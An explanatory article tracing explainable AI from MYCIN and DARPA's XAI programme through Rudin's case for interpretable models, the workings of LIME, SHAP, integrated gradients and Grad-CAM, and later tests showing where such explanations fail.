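# Explainable AI since 2015 and how generative AI changed it

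## What is explainable AI, and how did it become a research field after 2015?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into how to explain to people why an AI system gave a particular output. The explanation may be for the engineers who built the system, a doctor or loan officer who uses it, or a borrower affected by its output. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s, but the field took its present form after 2015, when systems that learn from data had become accurate enough for hospitals, lenders and courts to use, and too complicated for anyone to understand by inspecting them.

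### Basic terms

Most of the early work concerned predictive models, which take an input and return a label or a number. For example, a bank enters an applicant's income, debts and payment history and gets back a 12% chance of default. Generative models produce new content, such as pictures or text. A large language model (LLM), for example, can draft the bank's refusal letter. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution.

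The bank can get an explanation of its score in two ways. It can use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its decision rule, such as a scorecard that takes off 20 points for every missed payment. Or it can use a model that nobody can follow and compute a post-hoc explanation afterwards, for example that missed payments account for most of this applicant's score. When a post-hoc explanation gives each part of the input a number for its contribution, researchers call it a feature attribution. LIME and SHAP, the field's two best-known methods, both produce feature attributions.

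A local explanation covers one output, for example that two missed payments were the main reason the bank rejected this application. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, for example that missed payments move the score more than income does across all applicants. The explanations a person can compute also depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, a person can only send in inputs and read the outputs, like an applicant who resubmits the online form with a higher income to see if the answer changes. With white-box access, which the bank's own engineers have, a person can read the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activity.

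Finally, an explanation is faithful if it matches what determined the output, and plausible if it convinces people. A loan officer would find "missed payments" a plausible reason for a refusal, but it is unfaithful if the applicant's postcode determined the score. Plausible explanations can be unfaithful in practice too. Even *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which explanation methods gave intuitively reassuring accounts of untrained models.

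### From written rules to learned models

Expert systems brought AI significant commercial success in the 1980s, according to *What is an intelligent system?* (2020). Programmers built them by writing down a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, a pioneering example, helped physicians diagnose infectious diseases. It asked for the patient's age and sex and details of cultures from blood, saliva or urine. It then worked backwards from a possible conclusion, finding the rules that would establish it and looking for the facts those rules required. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, describes MYCIN as probably the first explanation method.

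The program applied a rule that a person had written at every step, so it could record its steps and print them in English. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) distinguishes "How" explanations, which gave the chain of rules that led to a conclusion, from "Why" explanations, which gave the relevant facts and the task the system was working on.

MYCIN's trace showed which rules the program had applied but not why they were correct, as Mueller, Hoffman, Clancey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*. A doctor who doubted a rule could only reread it. MYCIN's developers did not consider this a defect at the time, because getting any readable explanation out of a program was already a substantial advance.

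A neural network has no hand-written rules to trace. Training adjusts its weights, often millions of them, until the outputs fit the examples. An engineer can still record every step of the computation, but the record is a very long list of multiplications and additions that contains nothing a doctor would recognise as a reason. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) described several other learning methods as similarly opaque, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They didn't consider a return to hand-written rules viable, because those systems had proved too brittle for the real world and their traces had never met users' needs.

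### The DARPA programme

Gunning and Aha were writing about a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. According to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit, DARPA formulated the programme in 2015. David Gunning, who managed it, presented it to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016. Work ran from May 2017 to 2021, with 18 months for first demonstrations and 30 for comparative evaluations. The idea quickly attracted press attention, and by November 2017 Gunning had a slide showing 14 headlines from that year.

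DARPA defined an explainable AI system as one that could give a human user its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it would behave in future. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) turned this definition into questions that a user should be able to answer: why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. Only the first question concerns a single output. Answering the others requires knowledge of the system as a whole, which a feature attribution for one loan application does not provide.

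The programme had three strategies for building such systems. One of these, deep explanation, meant altering deep neural networks (networks with many layers) so that they learn features a person can name, or adding a component that generates explanations. Gunning (2017), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a programme update, gives the example of a classifier that labels a bird a downy woodpecker "because" it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. Gunning and Aha note that developers could train a second network to write such sentences without identifying the features that the first network used. The sentence about the red spot could then be plausible but unrelated to how the first network classified the bird.

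Under the interpretable-models strategy, researchers looked for learning techniques whose results a person can follow, such as Bayesian rule lists, which are short if-then lists that an algorithm learns from data. In model induction, researchers treated the original model as a black box. They ran it unchanged on many inputs and inferred a simpler model, now usually called a surrogate model, that approximately imitates it. Gunning and Aha's example was LIME, the 2016 method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin.

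Gunning had expected 8 to 12 developer teams, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and DARPA chose 11. They worked in two problem areas. In data analytics, an intelligence analyst has to decide which of the items a system finds in large amounts of video and text deserve attention. In autonomy, an operator has to decide which missions to assign to a drone or other vehicle trained by reinforcement learning, that is, through trial and reward. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page, the agency picked these areas to cover two kinds of machine learning and two kinds of military work.

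| Lead organisation | Area | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | both | deep networks that generate explanations, some of them chosen to suit the user's beliefs |
| Charles River Analytics | both | adding and removing concepts experimentally, then fitting a causal model of the effects |
| UCLA | both | graph models that break a scene or a task into parts |
| Oregon State | autonomy | a second network that condenses a decision into a few features for experts to name |
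| PARC | autonomy | layered models of a drone's task knowledge, in terms agreed with the user |
| Carnegie Mellon | autonomy | explainable reinforcement learning, including a search for the training data behind a behaviour |
| SRI International | analytics | networks that display the visual evidence for an answer |
| Raytheon BBN | analytics | matching single neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars |
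| UT Dallas | analytics | probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees |
| Texas A&M | analytics | shallow models that mimic deep ones |
| Rutgers | analytics | choosing the training examples that best teach a person how the model infers |

A twelfth team, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. One of its members, William Clancey, had analysed the limits of expert-system explanations in his 1979 dissertation. He lists the group's papers in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

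Testing was the most demanding part of the plan. Gunning and Aha held that no automatic score can settle whether an explanation is good, because that depends on how much it helps a person. So each team had to give people a task under four conditions: using its system with explanations, with partial explanations, and without explanations, and using a state-of-the-art system that had none. The experimenters would measure users' satisfaction and task performance, and test whether users could predict the system's behaviour in new situations and knew when to trust it.

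Matt Turek of DARPA, who co-wrote the programme's 2021 retrospective with Gunning and two colleagues, summarised the user studies in a slide presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. The studies had about 12,700 participants, some 10,800 of them working unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to be useful, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable for unusual cases. These findings support using explanations as a check on errors, though the slide gives no effect sizes.

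Some individual projects did well. Radiologists who saw Rutgers' teaching examples could predict the answers of an algorithm for detecting a collapsed lung better than they could predict the condition itself, which is useful for deciding when to overrule the algorithm. Berkeley used explanation techniques to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence, and accuracy on a bird dataset rose from 82.3% to 85.0%. Berkeley also found that letting users give a self-driving car advice raised their trust in it much more than explanations alone did. But the programme aimed to produce appropriate trust, so this result counts as a success only if the car deserved the added trust.

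### Accuracy against explainability

DARPA used a graph to motivate its explainable AI programme. The vertical axis shows learning performance (prediction accuracy in the 2016 version) and the horizontal axis shows explainability. Deep learning sits at the top left, accurate but opaque, and decision trees sit at the bottom right, explainable but less accurate. The programme aimed to fill the empty top right corner with methods that were both accurate and explainable. DARPA labelled the graph "notional", and Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" a tension between the two qualities.

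Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, co-authored the Bayesian rule lists that Gunning and Aha cited. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she rejects their graph because it isn't based on data and neither axis has a unit. Her main claim is that complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones on structured data (tables whose columns already stand for something, such as age or number of arrests), once the analyst has prepared the data properly. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records of cables going back to the 1890s. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But being able to read the models let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting those improved the predictions significantly.

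Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. From data on Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules. Predict an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise predict none. Rudin reports that the two have similar error rates. CORELS searches for the rule list with the smallest value of

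(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem in general, but CORELS solved this one exactly in under a minute.

The comparison shows that COMPAS's 130 factors made it no more accurate than a model using age, sex and prior offences. It is weaker evidence about complexity than it may seem, because trade secrecy makes COMPAS a black box. Rudin herself says experts designed it by hand and that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if the company published the model.

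Rudin also makes an argument that would hold even if black boxes were more accurate. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be equivalent to it and could replace it, so a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. An explanation can also match a model's outputs closely but misrepresent how it produces them. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data she used, so a surrogate model that relies on race could closely reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses it. For this reason, she thinks the news organisation ProPublica was wrong to conclude that COMPAS depended on race after fitting a linear model to its scores.

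An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. "A $5,000 rise in income would not have changed this decision" covers a tiny part of a lending model, yet it can be exactly true, and anyone who can query the model can check it. The objection to surrogates is much stronger, because a surrogate is meant to stand in for the model.

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. Failing that, sellers of black boxes should at least have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She admits that interpretable models take more computation and expert labour to build, but argues that avoiding flawed decisions about people's liberty or health justifies the extra resources.

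How often interpretability reduces accuracy depends on how often an equally good interpretable model exists. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) explains that there is no trade-off if at least one of the models accurate enough for the job is interpretable. If none is, using an interpretable model means losing some accuracy. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows by formal analysis that any relation between accuracy and interpretability can arise, so studies that find a loss of accuracy do not contradict studies that find a gain.

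*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks, in which opaque models outperformed interpretable ones by a limited margin. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off. In that study, interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain, which is some evidence against Rudin's position. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin wrote with colleagues, argues that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but concedes that making a model very small almost always reduces accuracy.

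Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there than for tables, though she believes designers can build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy. She also writes that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her experience is in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables. Nobody has a scorecard or rule list that can draft a letter or summarise a contract. Her rule would therefore allow a large language model for such tasks, and a person who wants to know why it wrote a particular sentence has to look for an explanation after the fact.

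## How do LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction?

In their basic forms, LIME and SHAP need only black-box access to a model. They remove parts of the input, run the model again, and turn the changes in its output into a feature attribution. To compute the attribution, LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the results, while SHAP divides the output among the features using a rule from game theory.

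### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole can still behave simply near one input, just as a short stretch of a curve is almost straight.

The user first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are usually words, and in a photo they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as super-pixels. LIME then takes four steps:

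1. It creates thousands of variants of the input by removing parts at random. Removed words disappear from a text, and removed patches of a photo turn grey.
2. It runs the model on each variant and records the output.
3. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a small number of the parts. The coefficient of each part is its attribution.

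If the model is a spam filter, for example, a coefficient of 0.2 for the word "prize" means that the word adds about 0.2 to the predicted probability of spam in emails very similar to the one being explained.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the original model and the sum runs over the variants z. L adds up the squared differences between the two models' outputs, each multiplied by the variant's weight, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original input and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off. Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for a model with at most K parts and to infinity for anything larger, so K is a strict limit. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression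 that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

LIME took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 variants of the input. It took around ten minutes to explain how Google's Inception network classified one photo. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the explanations' faithfulness only on models that were already readable, because they needed to know the right answer in advance. They trained these models to use at most ten features for any input, and LIME found more than 90% of the features the models used.

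"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes two cases in which LIME fails. A model that labels sepia photos "retro" relies on the colour of the whole picture, so no selection of patches can explain its answer. And if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well.

LIME helped find classifiers that were right for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism. It classified 94% of the test messages correctly, but LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

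In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same photos with LIME's explanations.

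| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the same students answered both times, and no comparison group looked again without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The classifier's reliance on snow was also easy to expose with LIME, because snow fills patches of the photo that LIME can highlight. The students might have learned much less about a classifier that relied on the photo's overall tint.

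### Shapley values

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way of sharing a payoff among players who cooperate. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose that the employees arrive one at a time, and note how much the profit rises when a particular employee, Anna, walks in. The rise depends on who is already there, so take the average over every possible order of arrival. This average is Anna's share. In symbols, the share of employee i is

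φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of employees, the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the profit when only that group works. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to the group. The first is the fraction of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four rules, or axioms:

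- The shares add up to the whole gain from having everyone at work.
- Two employees who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- An employee who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the same people run two businesses, each person's total share is the sum of their shares in the two.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put features in the place of employees and the model's output in the place of profit. They called the result SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They also pointed out that LIME and five other methods already explained predictions with a formula of the same form,

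g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They proved that, once someone has fixed what "absent" means, only the Shapley values give an explanation of this form with three properties. Local accuracy means that the contributions add up to the model's actual output for the input in question. Missingness means that a feature missing from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall. LIME can violate local accuracy or consistency because Ribeiro and colleagues chose its weights by rule of thumb.

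Common attribution methods for decision trees lacked consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small models of disease risk. The first gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. The second does the same but adds 10 for a cough. An older method follows a patient's path down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the expected output. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives the cough 40 points in the first model and 25 in the second, although the cough matters more in the second. The Shapley value of the cough rises from 30 to 35.

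### A loan example

Suppose that a bank's model scores applicants from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better risks. One applicant has a high income and a large loan that she is paying off. The model's expected score depends on which of these facts it has:

- neither: 0.30, the average for all applicants
- income only: 0.50
- debt only: 0.20
- both: 0.60

A debt of this size usually lowers the score, but for someone with her income it raises the score, perhaps because high earners who are paying off a large loan have shown that they can handle debt.

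Two features can be added in only two orders. If income comes first, it adds 0.20 and the debt then adds 0.10. If the debt comes first, it subtracts 0.10 and income then adds 0.40. The Shapley value of income is the average of 0.20 and 0.40, which is 0.30. The Shapley value of the debt is the average of 0.10 and −0.10, which is 0.00. Adding these to the starting value of 0.30 gives 0.60, the applicant's actual score, as local accuracy requires.

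A feature can influence the model's score and still get a value of zero. The applicant's score would have been 0.50 without the information about her debt, but the debt got zero because its two effects were opposite and cancelled out. A loan officer who saw "income 0.30, debt 0.00" would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had ignored the debt. The third axiom guarantees only that a feature with no influence gets zero.

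A linear surrogate has the same problem. If a LIME-style method weights all four cases equally, the best fit is 0.25 + 0.30 for income + 0.00 for debt. The table compares this fit with the sums the SHAP values produce.

| Features known | Model's score | Linear surrogate | SHAP values added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| income only | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| debt only | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
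| both | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The surrogate predicts 0.55 for the full application instead of 0.60. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the faithfulness of such an explanation by R², the proportion of the variation in the model's output that the explanation reproduces across all the ways of removing features. The surrogate has a high R² of 0.90, even though it leaves out the debt entirely. The SHAP values match the score exactly when both features or neither are known, but they miss by 0.10 when only one is known, so their R² is only 0.80.

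LIME itself would give more weight to cases close to the full application. If the weight halves with each feature removed, the coefficients become about 0.33 for income and 0.03 for debt. As the kernel width σ shrinks, they approach 0.40 and 0.10, which is how much the score falls when the bank removes only that feature from the full application. The applicant's debt could therefore appear irrelevant or mildly helpful depending on σ, which she does not see.

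Two numbers cannot fully describe this model, because income and debt have an interaction, an effect they produce only together. The interaction is 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.20. Lundberg and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values, which report this effect separately. Here they give 0.20 for income, −0.10 for debt and 0.20 for the interaction. Ordinary SHAP values assign half of the interaction to each feature, which is how debt's −0.10 becomes 0.00. Interaction values would have prevented the loan officer's mistake, but they make explanations much longer. A model with 30 features has 435 pairs, and pairs do not cover effects that need three or more features.

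### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most models cannot run without a value for debt, so leaving debt out means choosing something to put in its place. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a set of known features as the model's expected output given those features. Different ways of calculating this expectation can give different attributions for the same model and applicant.

The easiest way to handle an absent feature is to replace it with a fixed baseline, such as zero or the average. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary this can be, using a linear model whose inputs include a person's gender. If 0 stands for male and the baseline is zero, being male gets an attribution of 0. If the programmer swaps the codes and adjusts the model so that everyone still gets the same output, that attribution becomes −10.

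Another way is to draw replacement values from other people in the data and average the outputs. Drawing them from everyone gives marginal Shapley values. These can involve people who could hardly exist, such as an applicant with an income of £15,000 and a mortgage of £900,000. Drawing only from people who share the known features gives conditional Shapley values. This keeps the combinations realistic, but *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) notes that the calculation takes longer and may give credit to features with no influence on the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the two kinds agree only when the features are independent.

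Suppose a model gives high earners a score of 1 and everyone else 0. Half of the applicants are high earners, and they all live in one postcode, where no other applicants live. For a high earner, the marginal values are 0.50 for income and 0.00 for postcode, because the model never uses the postcode. The conditional values are 0.25 each, because the postcode alone is enough to tell whether an applicant is a high earner.

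Marginal values are better for finding out what the model computes. Conditional values can help show whether scores vary with race through a proxy, but they can also attribute part of a score to race when the model does not use it. Rudin accused ProPublica of making this mistake about COMPAS. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but because these are difficult to estimate, they suggested treating the features as independent in practice, which produces marginal values. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP value" which kind they are looking at.

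### Computing the values

The Shapley formula requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent features, and n features have 2ⁿ combinations. Thirty features have more than a billion, and 100 have about 10³⁰. Each combination may also take many runs of the model, because the software has to average over replacement values for the absent features.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for any kind of model, uses a sample of the combinations. They proved that a linear regression like LIME's produces the Shapley values if there is no penalty for complexity and each combination has the weight

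π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where s is the number of features present and C(n, s) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite when all features are present and when none are, which forces the regression to match the model exactly in those two cases. With ten features, a combination of one feature or of nine has a weight of 0.1, and a combination of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The most informative combinations are thus those in which a feature is almost alone and those in which almost nothing else is missing. LIME gives the nearly empty ones very little weight because they are far from the original.

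KernelSHAP samples only some combinations of features, fills in the absent features from a background set of examples, runs the model and fits the regression. This gives an estimate, so two runs can produce slightly different explanations. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) reduces this variation by pairing each combination with its opposite, for example income without debt and debt without income. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing helps, and in its worked example 256 samples gave estimates that were very accurate on average.

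TreeSHAP avoids sampling, but it works only for decision trees and ensembles of them, such as random forests. At each split, a tree sends an applicant left or right according to one feature, until she reaches a leaf that holds a score. If the feature at a split is absent, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of the training examples that took it. Repeating this for every combination of features would be slow, so TreeSHAP goes through the tree once and tracks the proportion of combinations of each size that would reach each branch. It needs the sizes because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on them. It can then add up the results from all the trees because of the fourth axiom.

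Lundberg and colleagues calculate that this reduces the running time from the order of T × L × 2ⁿ to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, n the number of features and D the greatest depth. With 100 features and a depth of ten, the last factor drops from about 10³⁰ to 100. Their implementation explained a prediction of a model with 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. The values are exact in that they include every combination of features, but they still depend on the decision to fill in absent features from the training data.

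### Questions that LIME and SHAP leave open

LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off without measuring what happens in between. Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), measures how a neural network's output changes as all the features move together from a baseline, such as a black image, to their actual values. At each point along the way, it takes the gradient for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes slightly. The attribution of feature i is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα, where F is the network, x the input, x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the distance covered. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. The gradient at the final input alone can be misleading, because a feature that has already had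 its full effect may have a gradient of zero there. The results can also differ from Shapley values. For a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the 1, because that number limits the output at every step, while a Shapley calculation attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these "somewhat subjective". Their method needs white-box access, but it takes only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, even for an image with thousands of pixels.

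*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for showing which parts of an image a convolutional network used to classify it. These networks pass an image through layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces coarse maps, each showing where one pattern, such as part of an object, occurs. Grad-CAM uses gradients to calculate how strongly each map affects the score for a class, say "cat". It then adds the maps together, weighted by these effects, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a heatmap of the areas that raised the score for "cat", and a second run can produce one for "dog" from the same photo. LIME can also explain each class separately, but it only observes how greying out patches changes the score, whereas Grad-CAM uses the network's internal maps. Grad-CAM is also much faster, because it needs only one forward pass and part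 of a backward pass. However, its heatmap may have only 14 × 14 cells, so it can show that the area containing the cat raised the score for "tiger cat" but not that the stripes did.

A counterfactual explanation shows a rejected applicant what would have to be different for her to get the loan, which attributions do not. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. To find a counterfactual, a program looks for an altered input x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y′, and the second how far the altered input is from the real one. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance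 d that divides the change in each feature by the amount that feature typically varies, and which tends to alter only a few features. They tried several distances on a model that predicted law students' grades. For Black students, the closest alternatives included a change of race, which proved that the model's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show whether the predictions depend on it, because it covers only one of many possible changes. The nearest alternative may also require something that the applicant cannot change, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several.

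### Why SHAP became the standard for tables

SHAP's success with tables of data probably owes more to speed and software than to its mathematics. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already used game theory to explain individual predictions in a 2010 paper, which Ribeiro and colleagues cite, but their method did not become a standard tool. Many models for tables are tree ensembles, and TreeSHAP could explain these in a fraction of a second. Lundberg and colleagues' code became part of XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used programs for building such models, so their users could get explanations with little extra work. Chen and colleagues described the shap package as the most famous software for estimating Shapley explanations.

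Fast calculation also let analysts explain every row of a table instead of just one. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) combines many local explanations into a picture of the whole model. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of values with a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They rank the features overall, plot how a feature's effect changes with its value, and explain the result for one person. The values suit these uses because they are all in the units of the model's output and add up to it. LIME can also select a set of representative examples, but its coefficients are not guaranteed to do this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes LIME as strictly local and SHAP as able to provide both local and global explanations.

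Tables also suit SHAP because their columns are ready-made features, such as "income" and "missed payments". With a photo or a text, someone first has to decide what counts as a feature and what to replace it with when it is left out. Models for photos and text are also usually neural networks, and TreeSHAP does not work on those.

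## How reliable did these explanations prove to be?

At first, researchers mostly judged explanation methods by whether the results looked sensible. From about 2018 they began testing the methods, and many popular ones did badly. Some faults were specific to certain methods, but others affect any attempt to describe a complicated model with one number per feature.

### Heatmaps that ignore the network

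In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps of image classifiers depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. A heatmap that shows what the network uses should then change completely. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than chance on new ones, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

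Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation calculates gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its heatmap of a bird hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this kind of map by a Grad-CAM map to get finer detail. The failed heatmaps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A person who sees the bird's outline light up can easily assume that the network has recognised the bird.

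Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the pattern of positive and negative attributions bore no relation to the original, but the shape of the bird was still visible because the method multiplies the gradients by the image's pixel values.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the images. If a photo contains only one object, a map of outlines will highlight it whatever the network has learned. The tests therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned, but someone with an ordinary photo still can't tell from the heatmap whether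 it has done so.

Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new image classifier, whose heatmaps changed considerably when its weights were randomised. But passing the test doesn't show that a heatmap is accurate, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

### Attention weights

Many text models contain an attention mechanism, which calculates a weight for how much information to take from each word. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and are available for every prediction without extra computation, so researchers often presented them as an explanation.

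Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the use of attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). In the models they tested, attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based attributions. Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. They argued that attention weights do not explain a model's answer if the model would have given the same answer while attending to other words.

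Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, after training, so no actual model had produced them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention, the resulting weights guided a simpler model less well than the originals did. They also found datasets on which a model that gave every word equal attention did about as well as one with learned attention, so the attention weights could explain little about the predictions on those datasets.

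Jain and Wallace's result makes it unsafe to read attention weights as *the* reason for a prediction, but the reply shows that the weights can still carry information about a model. Sawant and Krejčí similarly argue in their 2026 review that attention shows where information may be going, but not always what that information is or whether the prediction depended on it.

### When methods disagree

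Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

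To measure disagreement, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. One of their measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common,

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

and a stricter one, rank agreement, counts only features that also have the same rank. On a news classifier with words as features, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement on COMPAS was higher, but that means little, because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Two methods that chose five at random would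 agree on 71% of them on average.

For images, how well the explanation methods agreed depended on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when the features were whole regions of a photo. Between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, it was 0.001.

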